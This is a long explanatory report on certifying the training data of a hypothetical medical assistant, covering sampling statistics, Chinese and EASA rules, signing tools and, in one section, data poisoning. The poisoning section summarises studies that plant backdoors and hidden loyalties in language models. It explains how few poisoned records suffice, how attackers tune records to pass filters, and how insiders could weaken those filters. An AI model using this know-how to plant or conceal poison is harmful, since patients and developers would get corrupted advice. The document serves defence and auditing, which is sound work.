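In its guidance on machine learning, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls its approach learning assurance. With conventional aircraft software, engineers break a requirement for the whole system into smaller and smaller ones, until each describes a piece of code they can test. In a 2026 paper, EASA notes that this may not fully describe the behaviour of a system that learns from data, whose performance depends heavily on the data used in training and operation. Learning assurance therefore adds requirements for the data and derives them from the conditions in which the system will work. Roughly, the developer does the following:

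1. Describe how people will use the system, in a document called the concept of operations.
2. Describe the conditions in which the whole system will operate.
3. From these, work out the operational design domain, the conditions that the learned component itself must handle.
4. Derive from that domain which data the developer needs.
5. Show that the data represent the domain, and that the verification covers all of its dimensions and leaves no gap that affects safety.

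A component that warns pilots of a possible collision might have a domain with dimensions for altitude, speed, distance to the other aircraft and visibility, each with a lowest and highest value. The developer has to count the examples in each part of every range, and also the examples for each combination of parts. A dataset may contain many flights at high altitude and many at low speed but none that combine the two, and an aircraft at the limits of both altitude and speed may behave quite differently from one in the middle of its permitted range.

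A developer still has to decide how to write the domain down. EASA lists properties that the domain must have but gives no format or method for defining it (Werner, 2025, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications*). *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) proposes deriving it from the concept of operations, the wider operating conditions and a breakdown of the system's functions, and works through collision avoidance as an example. If the developer leaves out a dimension at this stage, the data can pass every later test and still have a gap.

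The rules are also unfinished. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first of two steps. In the second, planned for 2026, the agency would apply the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

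The medical company can use the method now. If it chose six age bands, three categories for pregnancy and breastfeeding, three levels of kidney function and ten common complaints, there would be 540 combinations, some of them impossible. A million records would average about 1,850 per combination, but a program that counts them might find 60,000 records on headaches in healthy adults and four on pain relief for pregnant women with severe kidney disease.

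The company could ask its clinicians to write more records for that group. Or it could declare the group outside the intended use, add a clause requiring the assistant to refer these patients to a doctor, and include records that teach it to do so. Either choice is better than having the model extrapolate from records about other patients.

Some of the aviation approach doesn't transfer well. Instruments measure an aircraft's altitude, but patients describe themselves in their own words and may not mention that they are pregnant. Many records will therefore have no value for some dimensions. The company should count "not stated" as a value and check that the answers in those records include a question about the missing detail when it matters.

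### How many records to read

Some faults only a person can find, and nobody can read a million records carefully. The company can read a random sample and calculate what a clean result means. Suppose a share p of the records is bad. Each randomly chosen record is good with probability 1 − p, so the probability that n of them are all good is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a fraction p of the corpus is bad, the chance that a random sample of n records contains no bad ones is about (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, the company wants this chance to be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). If 1% of the corpus were bad, the company would need to sample 299 records.

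This calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every bad record they read. If they catch only 80% of them, the chance that a record is bad and someone notices falls from 1% to 0.8%. Replacing p with 0.008 in the formula raises the required sample from 299 records to 373.

| Share of bad records | Number in a million | Records to read if reviewers catch all | Records to read if reviewers catch 80% |
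|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 59 | 74 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 299 | 373 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 29,956 | 37,446 |

The size of the corpus hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. The checking time depends on how rare a fault the company wants to rule out. At two minutes a record, 299 records take ten hours, 2,995 take a hundred and 29,956 take a thousand. The company drew 200 records from each source when it traced their origins. If 1% of a source's records had been faulty, that sample would have had a 13% chance of missing them all.

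These figures apply only if the reviewers find no bad records in the sample. If they find one among the 299, they can't dismiss it as an exception and pass the corpus. To allow for one, they would have had to plan for a sample of 473 records to get the same confidence. They also can't know that they catch 80% of bad records unless someone has measured it, for instance by adding 50 records with known errors to the sample. The company still needs other methods for records that an attacker has planted.

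### China's thresholds

China has included sampling in a national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The standard is meant to support the registration and testing of services that can influence public opinion. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and DeepSeek helped to draft it.

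A provider must sample each data source before collecting from it and again afterwards. A source can be a web domain, a supplier or a public dataset. If more than 5% of its content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not use it. That phrase covers 29 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. The standard has separate rules for labels:

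- Staff must check a sample from every batch of labels that teach the model to do a task. If they find inaccurate ones, they label the whole batch again.
- At least one reviewer must approve every single label that is meant to make the model's answers safer.
- The person who reviews a label can't be the person who wrote it.

An appendix "for reference" describes how an assessor might test the training data. People review at least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Programs then check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of what they check must be acceptable.

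For the assistant, a sample of 4,000 records is large enough that a corpus with 5% unacceptable records would almost certainly fail. But the pass mark allows 160 unacceptable records in the sample, so a corpus with 40,000 in a million would pass about half the time. The limit for each source is looser. The outside supplier could deliver 17,500 unacceptable records among its 350,000 and stay within the limit, and the standard gives no minimum sample size for that check.

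The thresholds also don't measure medical accuracy. Harmful false information is one of the 29 kinds, but plain inaccuracy in a medical service is in a separate part of the list, which the limit for sources doesn't cover. CSET's editors question how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given competition between Chinese AI companies.

### Certificates that others can recalculate

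In the Chinese scheme, outsiders have to trust whoever drew and read the sample. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a certificate that others could recalculate. It was designed for datasets of computer code after interviews with 18 researchers and engineers, several of whom had abandoned poor-quality datasets without telling anyone. The certificate is still a proposal, with no trial results.

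Someone who wants a dataset certified submits its root hash, the property to test, the program that tests it, and the highest failure rate they will accept. A public random seed then determines which records to check and in what order, so the owner can't choose records likely to pass. Volunteers run the tests, and arbiters repeat them before signing the result. The certificate lists the number of records tested, the number that failed, and a lower and an upper limit for the true failure rate. It reads "clean" if the upper limit is no higher than the accepted rate, "dirty" if the lower limit is at least that rate, and "pending" otherwise.

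SIEVE lets people look at the results whenever they like and stop when they have a decision. With the simple rule above, this would be cheating. A team that checks the result after every hundred records and stops at the first good one gives luck many chances to help. SIEVE allows for this with wider limits. The upper limit is the smallest rate u above the observed failure rate f for which

t × d(f, u) ≥ ln(2 log₂(2t) / δ).

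Here t is the number of records tested, and δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The function d(f, u) = f ln(f/u) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − u)) measures how badly a true rate of u would fit the observed rate f. If no records fail, the team must test about 600 to bring the upper limit down to 1%, about twice the 299 that a fixed plan requires.

The proposal's example doesn't follow this formula. It has 7 failures in 2,500 records, a rate of 0.28%, and gives an upper limit of 0.48%. That is just under the accepted rate of 0.5%, so the certificate reads "clean". The formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83%, which would make the result "pending". At the same failure rate, the team would have to test about 11,000 records to reach "clean". Readers can find this mistake only because the certificate includes the counts.

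SIEVE assumes that a test always gives the same answer for the same record. This is true of the assistant's format and range tests, but two pharmacists may disagree about whether an answer is misleading, so an arbiter who repeats their work could get a different count. Volunteers would also have to see the sampled records, which the company may not want to show to strangers.

### When the errors are few but concentrated

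A pass rate counts every record equally. Methotrexate is a drug that people with arthritis usually take once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose the assistant's corpus has 300 records about the weekly dose and all of them say "daily". The other 99.97% of the records are correct, so the corpus would pass any threshold mentioned so far. A random sample of 2,995 records has a 41% chance of containing none of the 300. The assistant would still have learned the wrong advice, because every record about the weekly dose is wrong.

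The same problem appears on a larger scale in RVL-CDIP, where the overall error rate is 10.5% but nearly a third of the letters are wrong. Shanghai AI Laboratory's tool also obscures such differences, because it combines its findings into one weighted score.

The company should therefore set a pass mark for each group of records as well as for the whole. Its pharmacists could list the 40 drugs for which a mistake is most dangerous. They could then read 299 records on each drug, or every record if a drug has only a few hundred. That is at most about 12,000 records, or 400 hours at two minutes each. The certificate should give the result for the worst group next to the average.

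Grouping by drug only finds errors concentrated in answers about particular drugs. A hundred bad answers about a hundred different drugs might all come from one contractor or one language model. The company should use its provenance records to sort the sample by author and generating model before it accepts an overall pass rate.

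## Searching for deliberate poisoning

Content checks catch honest mistakes because nobody is trying to hide them. A tired clinician's wrong doses turn up all over the corpus, some of them break a rule that a program tests, and a pharmacist who reads one will usually recognise it. An attacker can design errors to avoid these checks. If the pass mark tolerates minor errors in 1% of the assistant's records, there is room for 10,000 planted records. The attacker can also run a public filter on drafts and submit only those that pass. The program that looks for wrong labels won't help much either, since it tends to miss consistent errors.

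### How few records an attacker needs

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control some percentage of a corpus, which would make large corpora hard to poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise.

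A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to the medical company's situation. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 records to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned records the attack needed. The company therefore can't make a bad supplier's records safe by mixing them with good ones.

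Teaching a model to produce gibberish is easy, though, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also leave open whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They argue more confidently that attacks become easier as models grow, because the corpus gets bigger while the attacker's task stays the same, but they did not test this above 13 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the leading models are much larger, and that a result about gibberish doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a model to steal data.

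Later experiments suggest that planting subtler behaviour does require more poisoned data. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pre-training data of models with up to 4 billion parameters so that a trigger in the prompt would make them run an attacker's command. They then trained the models on clean data to work as agents that type commands into a computer. With 0.1% of the pre-training text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. With the weaker trigger and only 2,500 poisoned documents, the figure fell to 1.4%, though this comes from a single training run.

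Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents. A similar amount of poison therefore produced gibberish reliably but a harmful command only occasionally, though the clean training afterwards may explain part of the difference. Lamerton and Roger found a similar gap in fine-tuning. Installing a simple backdoor with a fixed phrase took fewer than 900 examples, while installing their hidden political loyalty took the full set of about 60,000.

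The evidence on whether later training removes poison is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) taught small models to favour one company over a rival, such as one vaccine maker over another. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the text raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. After fine-tuning on clean data, only 2.6 points remained, and smaller models kept more of the bias. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor after clean training. The two teams planted different behaviours, so both results may hold.

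This matters less for the assistant because the company's fine-tuning is the last stage, so no later training would remove a preference for one drug maker in its records.

### What random sampling can find

If 250 poisoned documents are hidden among a billion, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 0.25% chance of containing at least one. To have a 95% chance of finding one, reviewers would have to read about 12 million documents, which would take 400,000 hours at two minutes each.

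If the same 250 were among the assistant's million records, a sample of about 12,000 would be enough, and reading it would take 400 hours. The company could manage that, but reviewers are less likely to recognise poison than an ordinary error. A pharmacist would have no reason to object to one polite answer that recommends a particular brand of painkiller, and may only notice the problem by comparing several hundred such answers.

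### How much a very good filter helps

A filter can read every document rather than just a sample. Banerjee and Aarne work out how accurate it would have to be. They start from Souly's 250 documents, which at 1,150 tokens each come to about 287,000 tokens. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 287 million tokens to get that many through. They then consider a model with 5 trillion parameters and 20 training tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in total. The attacker's 287 million would still be only 0.00029% of that corpus.

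If a filter catches a share r of planted records, an attacker who needs k of them to survive must plant k / (1 − r) records. The same calculation has quite different implications for a small corpus. The last column below applies if 250 records would also be enough to poison the assistant.

| Share of poison the filter catches | Tokens the attacker must plant | Share of a 100-trillion-token corpus | Records needed to poison the assistant |
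|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287,000 | 0.00000029% | 250 |
| 99% | 29 million | 0.000029% | 25,000 |
| 99.9% | 287 million | 0.00029% | 250,000 |

A filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned records forces an attacker to place a thousand times as much text. In a corpus of a million records, the 250,000 needed would show up in the manifest and the supplier records, so the filter would protect the assistant well. A huge web corpus would still be exposed, though placing the extra text would take more work and leave more traces.

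Some of the inputs are uncertain. Souly's paper gives an average of 1,680 tokens per document, so the attacker would need more tokens, 420 million or 0.00042% of the corpus, but this hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the imagined model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest one Souly and colleagues trained. Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones did, so an attacker may not need more poisoned data for a larger model. But 250 documents may be far too few if the attacker wants something subtler than gibberish.

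The arithmetic also holds only if the filter misses poison at random. A filter might catch every record that contains strange strings of characters and miss every one that makes a false claim in ordinary prose. An attacker who knows this will write only ordinary prose and again need just 250 documents. Without that knowledge, an attacker might plant a billion tokens of strange strings and get nothing through. Similarly, two filters in a row that each catch 99% of poison will together catch 99.99% only if their misses are independent, and filters trained on similar examples tend to miss similar records.

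Finally, Banerjee and Aarne assume no false alarms, though they acknowledge that real filters also remove a lot of good data. Suppose a filter catches nearly all the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of good documents. In a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would wrongly flag about a million, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents would be poisoned. In the assistant's corpus, it would flag about 1,000 good records along with the 250 poisoned ones, and a pharmacist could read all of them in a week.

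A developer with a million flagged web pages will probably delete them unread. That does little harm if the false alarms are spread evenly, but they may not be. A filter that looks for dangerous medical advice is likely to flag honest answers about overdoses, which are especially important for training the assistant.

### How filters have performed

The filters that developers already use on web data are bad at finding poison, which they weren't built to do. Graf and colleagues replaced the visitors' comments on saved web pages with poisoned ones, then ran the pages through the open filters behind Dolma 3, a public pre-training corpus. After text extraction, 5.5% of the poisoned pages survived filtering, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two rates.

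They also tested having a language model rewrite the text before training, which some developers do to improve its quality. Rewriting removed gibberish poison but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims. This makes sense, since a good rewrite preserves the meaning. Graf and colleagues suggest extracting visitors' comments separately from the main text, so that developers can filter them more strictly or drop them. The medical company should drop the comments from the public health pages it collects.

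Banerjee and Aarne report that filters built specifically to find poison detect it well in controlled tests but raise too many false alarms at the scale of a pre-training corpus. They give no rates. Some poisoned data has even passed filters designed to catch that exact kind of poison.

However, monitoring the dataset caught the hidden loyalty in Lamerton and Roger's study when questioning the finished model missed it, though the evidence is thin. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, the monitor gave its highest rating to seven records in a sample of 100, and five of them were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, it gave that rating to three records, and one was poisoned.

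### Testing the filter with planted records

For the assistant, the test with planted records that Banerjee and Aarne propose could go as follows:

1. Pharmacists who don't maintain the filter write several hundred bad records of different kinds, such as answers that push one brand or give a dangerous dose only to a certain group of patients.
2. They record a hash for each one and keep the list away from the filter's maintainers.
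3. An engineer mixes the records into a copy of the incoming data and runs the filter on it.
4. The pharmacists count how many it caught, separately for each kind.
5. The engineer deletes the copy, and a program checks that none of the planted hashes appears in the real corpus.

The last step is essential, because a forgotten test record is itself poison.

The sampling rule for ordinary errors also shows how much confidence a perfect test score justifies. If the filter catches all of 299 planted records, the company can be 95% confident that the filter catches at least 99% of records like them. For 99.9%, it would have to catch all of 2,995. Anyone who claims that a filter catches 99.9% should be able to produce a test of about that size.

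As with the other checkers, the company should also measure false alarms on approved records, because a filter that flags everything would catch every planted record.

A planted test is most useful for noticing change. If the filter caught 96% of the brand answers in March and catches 70% in April, someone has altered the filter or broken it. The test is much less useful for judging whether the filter would catch an attacker's own records, because these may not resemble anything the pharmacists thought of. The pharmacists should write new test records regularly. Otherwise the maintainers may learn the old ones, and the filter will get better at the test but not at finding poison.

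### Protecting the filter itself

An insider who can weaken the filter doesn't need to write poisoned data subtle enough to evade it. The insider can swap the filter for a worse one or interfere with its development so that it never works properly, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Many filters are trained models, so a few thousand harmful answers labelled "safe" in the filter's training data may teach it to let similar ones through. Inspections of the filter's code could all miss this kind of tampering.

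The company should list the filter's weights, settings and training data in the manifest along with its code, and ask someone to review a sample of the training labels. The two people who approve a change to the filter should not be able to edit the log that records it.

Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters confidential, so that attackers can't practise on them. They suggest dividing the work between teams so that no ordinary employee knows the whole system, but admit that this slows people down, may produce worse filters, and concentrates power in the few who know it. Secrecy also makes the filter harder for outsiders to judge. A reasonable compromise is to publish the results of the planted tests and show the filter only to the auditor.

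### Searching for one feared behaviour

The company can list the few behaviours it fears most and search for records that would teach them. Banerjee and Aarne think this is easier than filtering for poison in general because there may be few catastrophic behaviours. They still list it as an open problem and report no detection or false-alarm rates.

Suppose the company worries that someone wants the assistant to favour a painkiller called Doloran (an invented brand). A program can collect every record that mentions it, perhaps 3,000. The company then compares how often each source recommends Doloran. If 2% of the clinicians' answers about pain recommend it but 11% of the outside supplier's do, a pharmacist should read all the supplier's Doloran records together. She can also look for answers that recommend Doloran where the national formulary recommends a different treatment, and check whether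 these share an author, a date or an unusual phrase.

This method finds patterns that can't be seen in single records, and it takes days rather than months. It can't find a behaviour that nobody thought to list. It may also miss records that never name the brand, such as those that only criticise its competitors.

### Tracing a bad answer back to its records

If a trained model does something suspicious, the developer can use data attribution to try to find the training records that caused it. The direct method is to remove one record, retrain the model and see whether the behavior changes, but repeating this for a million records is infeasible. Attribution methods instead estimate each record's effect and list the records that seem to have influenced the behavior most.

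Testers might notice that the assistant recommends Doloran to people who mention a bad back. Attribution could then identify the 50 training records that most influenced that answer. If provenance records showed that 40 of them came from one contractor, the company could examine everything else that contractor wrote. Banerjee and Aarne include attribution among the tools for auditing data but give no measured rates for it. Attribution also needs a suspicious answer to start from, so it is more useful for investigating an incident than for showing that a corpus is clean.

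### Scanning a trained model for backdoors

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that looks for backdoors in a model's weights without being given the trigger or the planted behaviour. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise poisoned records more strongly than clean ones. The scanner first prompts the model with the formatting marks that normally structure a conversation, which can make it repeat fragments of its training data. It then picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly. It produces a ranked list of likely triggers.

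Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In its announcement, Microsoft claims a low false-positive rate but gives no figure for it or for the detection rate. The scanner works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and less well when it produces open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

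An independent test gives some reason for caution. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports sampling 512 short texts from a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor. The test checked only whether the model would leak its trigger and did not use the rest of the scanner. The trigger was also a way of talking rather than a fixed phrase, which makes it harder to recover.

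Anyone who relies on a scan should also ask how it produced its result. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes one method that reconstructs a possible trigger and a possible target response. The method adds the trigger to harmless prompts and scores the model by the share that produce the response. Someone has to choose the score at which a model fails, so a certificate should state that threshold with the result, as it should for overlap with test questions.

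The medical company has the weights of its base model, so it can use a scanner before certifying the records. It should scan the base model, fine-tune a trial copy on the frozen corpus, and scan that copy too. A likely trigger that appears only in the second scan would point to the new records. However, the company has most reason to fear a general preference for one drug, with no trigger phrase or fixed wording, and the scanner is least suited to finding that kind of poison.

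Hu and colleagues consider checking a model's actions before they take effect a more practical defence, because no search can guarantee clean data. For the assistant, a program could compare every dose in an answer with the formulary before the user sees it. This would protect patients from some kinds of undetected poison, but it would not help anyone certify the corpus.

### What a certifier can honestly write

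After a clean search, a certifier can't write that the corpus is free from poisoning. The honest statement describes the search and its measured limits. For the assistant, it might read:

> We searched for deliberate poisoning in the corpus identified by the Merkle root above. Our filter, whose hash is attached, caught all 299 test records that our pharmacists planted and wrongly flagged 0.8% of 5,000 approved records. It flagged 8,140 records in the corpus. Two reviewers read them all and found no sign of poisoning. We also searched for records that favour any of 12 named products and, using the attached settings, scanned a trial model for trigger phrases. We found neither. These methods may miss poison that differs from our test records, favours a product we did not list, or has no fixed trigger. A few hundred such records could be enough to change the model's behaviour.

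The company's managers may want to cut the last two sentences. The certifier should refuse to sign without them, because a reader who sees only the successful tests will assume that the search could have found anything.

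## Signing the result and keeping the signature meaningful

The certifier's account of the poisoning search is one entry in a longer statement, which the company signs after finishing all the checks. Someone who reads the statement a year later and has never met the reviewers should be able to tell which files they checked, which requirements they applied and what they found.

### What the signed statement contains

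Suppose the outside supplier has replaced its rejected delivery and the new records have passed a fresh trace, so the corpus again has a million records. The company's statement might look like this, with invented entries and shortened hashes:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus | Version 7; 1,000,000 records; Merkle root 7c41…e09a |
| Specification | Version 12; SHA-256 hash b82f…1d36 |
| Approved use | Fine-tuning the medical assistant |
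| Requirements applied | Content requirements, version 3; hash 05de…77c2 |
| Specification check | VeriSpec with Claude Opus 5, five runs: two contradictions confirmed, both corrected; none found on a second search |
| Origins | 200 records traced from each source; highest failure rate 3% |
| Contents | Dose checker 2.4 run on all records. Pharmacists read 2,995 random records: no dangerous errors, 11 minor ones. They also read 11,400 records on 40 high-risk drugs: no dangerous errors; worst drug, 2 minor errors in 299 |
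| Poisoning | Filter 1.8 caught 299 of 299 planted records; two reviewers read all 8,140 records it flagged and found no poisoning |
| Known exceptions | Too few records on pregnant women with severe kidney disease, so the assistant must refer them to a doctor. The search may miss poison unlike the planted records, and a few hundred such records could be enough to change the model's behaviour |
| Approved by | R. Patel, chief medical officer, for the medical content; S. Novak, head of data, for the files and their origins |
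| Date | 5 October 2026 |
| Lapses | 5 April 2027, or earlier if a new edition of the national formulary appears |

The hash of the requirements lets a reader confirm which pass marks applied. If someone finds a bug in version 2.4 of the dose checker, the recorded tool versions let the company look up every corpus it approved using that version. The head of data can't judge whether a dose is correct, and the chief medical officer probably can't check a hash, so the two approvers vouch for different things.

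*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a "claimant model", in which every claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". A reader decides whether to trust A, checks the signature, and only then relies on the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the reader knows to trust A less next time. CoSAI applies this to claims about a file's hash, how someone produced the file, and any other property, such as a test result.

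Signing works only if the signer has something to lose. A supplier that trades under a new name every year can sign false claims and disappear, whereas a hospital or an established auditor can't do so as easily. CoSAI overstates the protection signing gives when it describes producers who sign as "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures". If a medical company signs a statement that two reviewers read 8,140 records when they read only 500, the signature is evidence against the company.

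### How the tools fit together

If the company signs the statement as an ordinary document, a program can't easily check it before each training run. Several free tools produce statements that programs can check.

**in-toto** is an open format for the statement itself. Its *Statement layer specification* divides a statement into a subject, which lists the files and their hashes, and a predicate, which holds the claims. In the table above, the top two rows are the subject and the rest are the predicate. Programs match the subject by hash alone, so the statement still applies if the company renames the corpus. If a statement gives several kinds of hash for one file, a match on any of them is enough, so an attacker would have to forge only the weakest. The company should therefore leave out old, weak kinds such as MD5.

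**OpenSSF Model Signing** (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, packages the statement with its signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that contains a manifest of hashes and one signature over the whole manifest. A single signature over both the corpus and the specification prevents someone from pairing the current corpus with last year's specification. If the company signed them separately, both signatures would still verify for that mismatched pair.

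It isn't entirely clear how ready OMS is for datasets. Maruseac and colleagues say a manifest can cover datasets, but Google (2025) described signing datasets as a future goal, and CoSAI wrote later that year that the software for this was not yet in place. Since the manifest is a list of file hashes, the company could probably use OMS for its corpus now. But it would have to add the Merkle root, because OMS hashes files rather than records. It would also have to define its own fields for requirements and exceptions, since OMS had no standard ones when it came out in June 2025.

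With **Sigstore**, nobody has to guard a signing key for years. The chief medical officer logs in with her work email account, and her computer creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to her email address. The certificate is valid for ten minutes, according to Sigstore's *Fulcio*. Her computer signs the statement and discards the private key. Sigstore's public log records the hash, the signature, the certificate and the time.

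Anyone can check the signature years later, because the log entry shows that the signer's certificate was valid at the time of signing. Sigstore's *Security model* warns that the log's operator could fake times within a short window and that long-term trust depends on people monitoring the log. A company that wants to keep its signing activity private can run its own copy of Sigstore, but it then controls the log, which makes the log much less useful to outsiders.

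**SLSA** deals with how someone produced the files. SLSA's *Build* track has four levels:

- Level 0 has no requirements.
- Level 1 requires a record of how the producer built the package, which mainly helps to find mistakes.
- Level 2 requires a hosted platform to generate and sign that record, which protects against tampering after the build.
- Level 3 requires a hardened platform, which protects against tampering during the build.

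The run that filters and combines the records is the assistant's closest equivalent to a build. At level 2, the engineer who loosened the duplicate filter over a weekend would have left a signed record of the new setting. The specification fits better under the Source Track, which SLSA added in version 1.2 for text that people edit. Level 2 of that track focuses on the history of changes, and level 3 on technical controls that are always in force. The owner of the text decides the approval process, so a reader also needs to know which process the owner chose.

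### Three systems that automate the work

People who write these statements by hand make mistakes, and some will lie. Several research groups have designed systems that record the facts while the work happens.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a prototype, built at Intel, that runs each stage of the work inside a secure enclave. A small program alongside each stage hashes the inputs and outputs, records the settings, and signs the result with a hardware-generated key. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a checker can trace a finished model back to the data. Before a stage accepts a file, Atlas compares the file's hash with the approved hash in a log.

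In preliminary tests on two fine-tuning pipelines, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time. Users have to trust the hardware and whoever keeps the list of approved hashes, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines. Spoczynski and colleagues report that support for verifying GPUs, which do most of the computation in training, is still a problem.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) avoids special hardware by having the training platform attest to how a model was trained. A developer uploads data, a starting model and settings, but can't run their own code. The platform trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials. Hashing and signing took 0.35 to 0.39 seconds per job, while training took 13 to 231 seconds, so the overhead was about 3% for the shortest job and 0.2% for the longest.

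AIBoMGen achieves this by limiting what people can train. It handles only classification and regression on tables and images, so it couldn't fine-tune the medical assistant. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, not ready for production, and acknowledge that it will accept poisoned data in the correct format because it doesn't check the data's quality or the intent behind it.

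*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks a file's signed claims when someone wants to use it in training or deployment, then allows, blocks or quarantines the file. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run hidden code when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing so that a person can ask the publisher for it.

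Tan and colleagues' list of claims about training is worth copying. It includes the version and hash of each dataset, how the developer sampled from it, the training scripts, the software versions and the random seeds. The sampling policy is easy to forget, but it matters because a developer could train on a certified corpus and still show the model one supplier's records ten times as often as the rest. This is a position paper, and Tan and colleagues plan to measure the gate's overhead but have not yet done so.

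The gate is the most practical of the three for the medical company. A short script could block training unless both approvers have signed a current statement for the exact files on the machine. Atlas and AIBoMGen do more to link the finished model to its data, but neither can verify that a pharmacist read any of the material.

### How far signing has spread

Publishers have started to sign models, but there is much less evidence that they sign training data. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* says that the company has used OMS to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. It signs them just before publication, so the signature can't reveal earlier tampering. For this reason, CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and adding another signature at publication.

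NVIDIA's instructions also tell users to download its public certificate from the same service as the model. Someone who took over that service could replace the model, the signature and the certificate together, so a careful user should get the certificate from a separate source.

Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, has tried signing models automatically under the uploader's identity. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated OMS but also calls the work an experiment and a prototype.

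Most models on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, don't name the data that a signature might cover. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models declare their training datasets in their metadata. Many of the others are probably abandoned experiments, since only 7.7% of the models have received a "like". Still, a buyer who insisted on a signed statement about training data would have few models to choose from.

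### Who holds the key

A valid signature is only as trustworthy as the people who can produce one. The medical company could hold the only key, share responsibility for signing with an auditor, or submit its corpus to a public body to be signed.

| Who signs | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Fast, and no outsider has to see the data | A dishonest manager can order a false statement |
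| Developer and auditor, each with a key | A false statement needs two dishonest or careless parties | Slower, and the auditor may depend on the developer's fees |
| Public body | No commercial interest in the result | Needs expert staff, and one stolen key affects every developer |

Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back a platform like theirs. Their prototype signs everything with a single key, which would attract attackers if many companies relied on it. They suggest that each organisation could instead keep its own key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing the key, and register the matching public key with the platform.

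For the medical company, joint signing makes the most sense. The company and the auditor could split one key so that neither can sign alone, but separate signatures make it clearer who vouches for what. The company would sign the whole statement. The auditor might sign only a claim that it reread 300 random records and found the same results. The training program must require both signatures, since otherwise the company could go ahead with only its own.

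### How signatures fail

**A signature can be genuine even when the signed claim is false**, so an auditor needs other evidence to detect this. Reading 8,140 flagged records at two minutes each takes about 271 hours, so if the timesheets show that each reviewer spent two days on the job, the reviewers didn't read every record. An auditor can also ask the reviewers why they passed each record in a sample. A company should therefore keep its reviewers' notes for as long as the statement is in force.

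The signer may also be honest but mistaken. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders got their code into the product before the company signed it, so customers received malicious software with a genuine signature. CoSAI cites the attack as an example of what happens when signing keys leak, but it is a better example of this problem.

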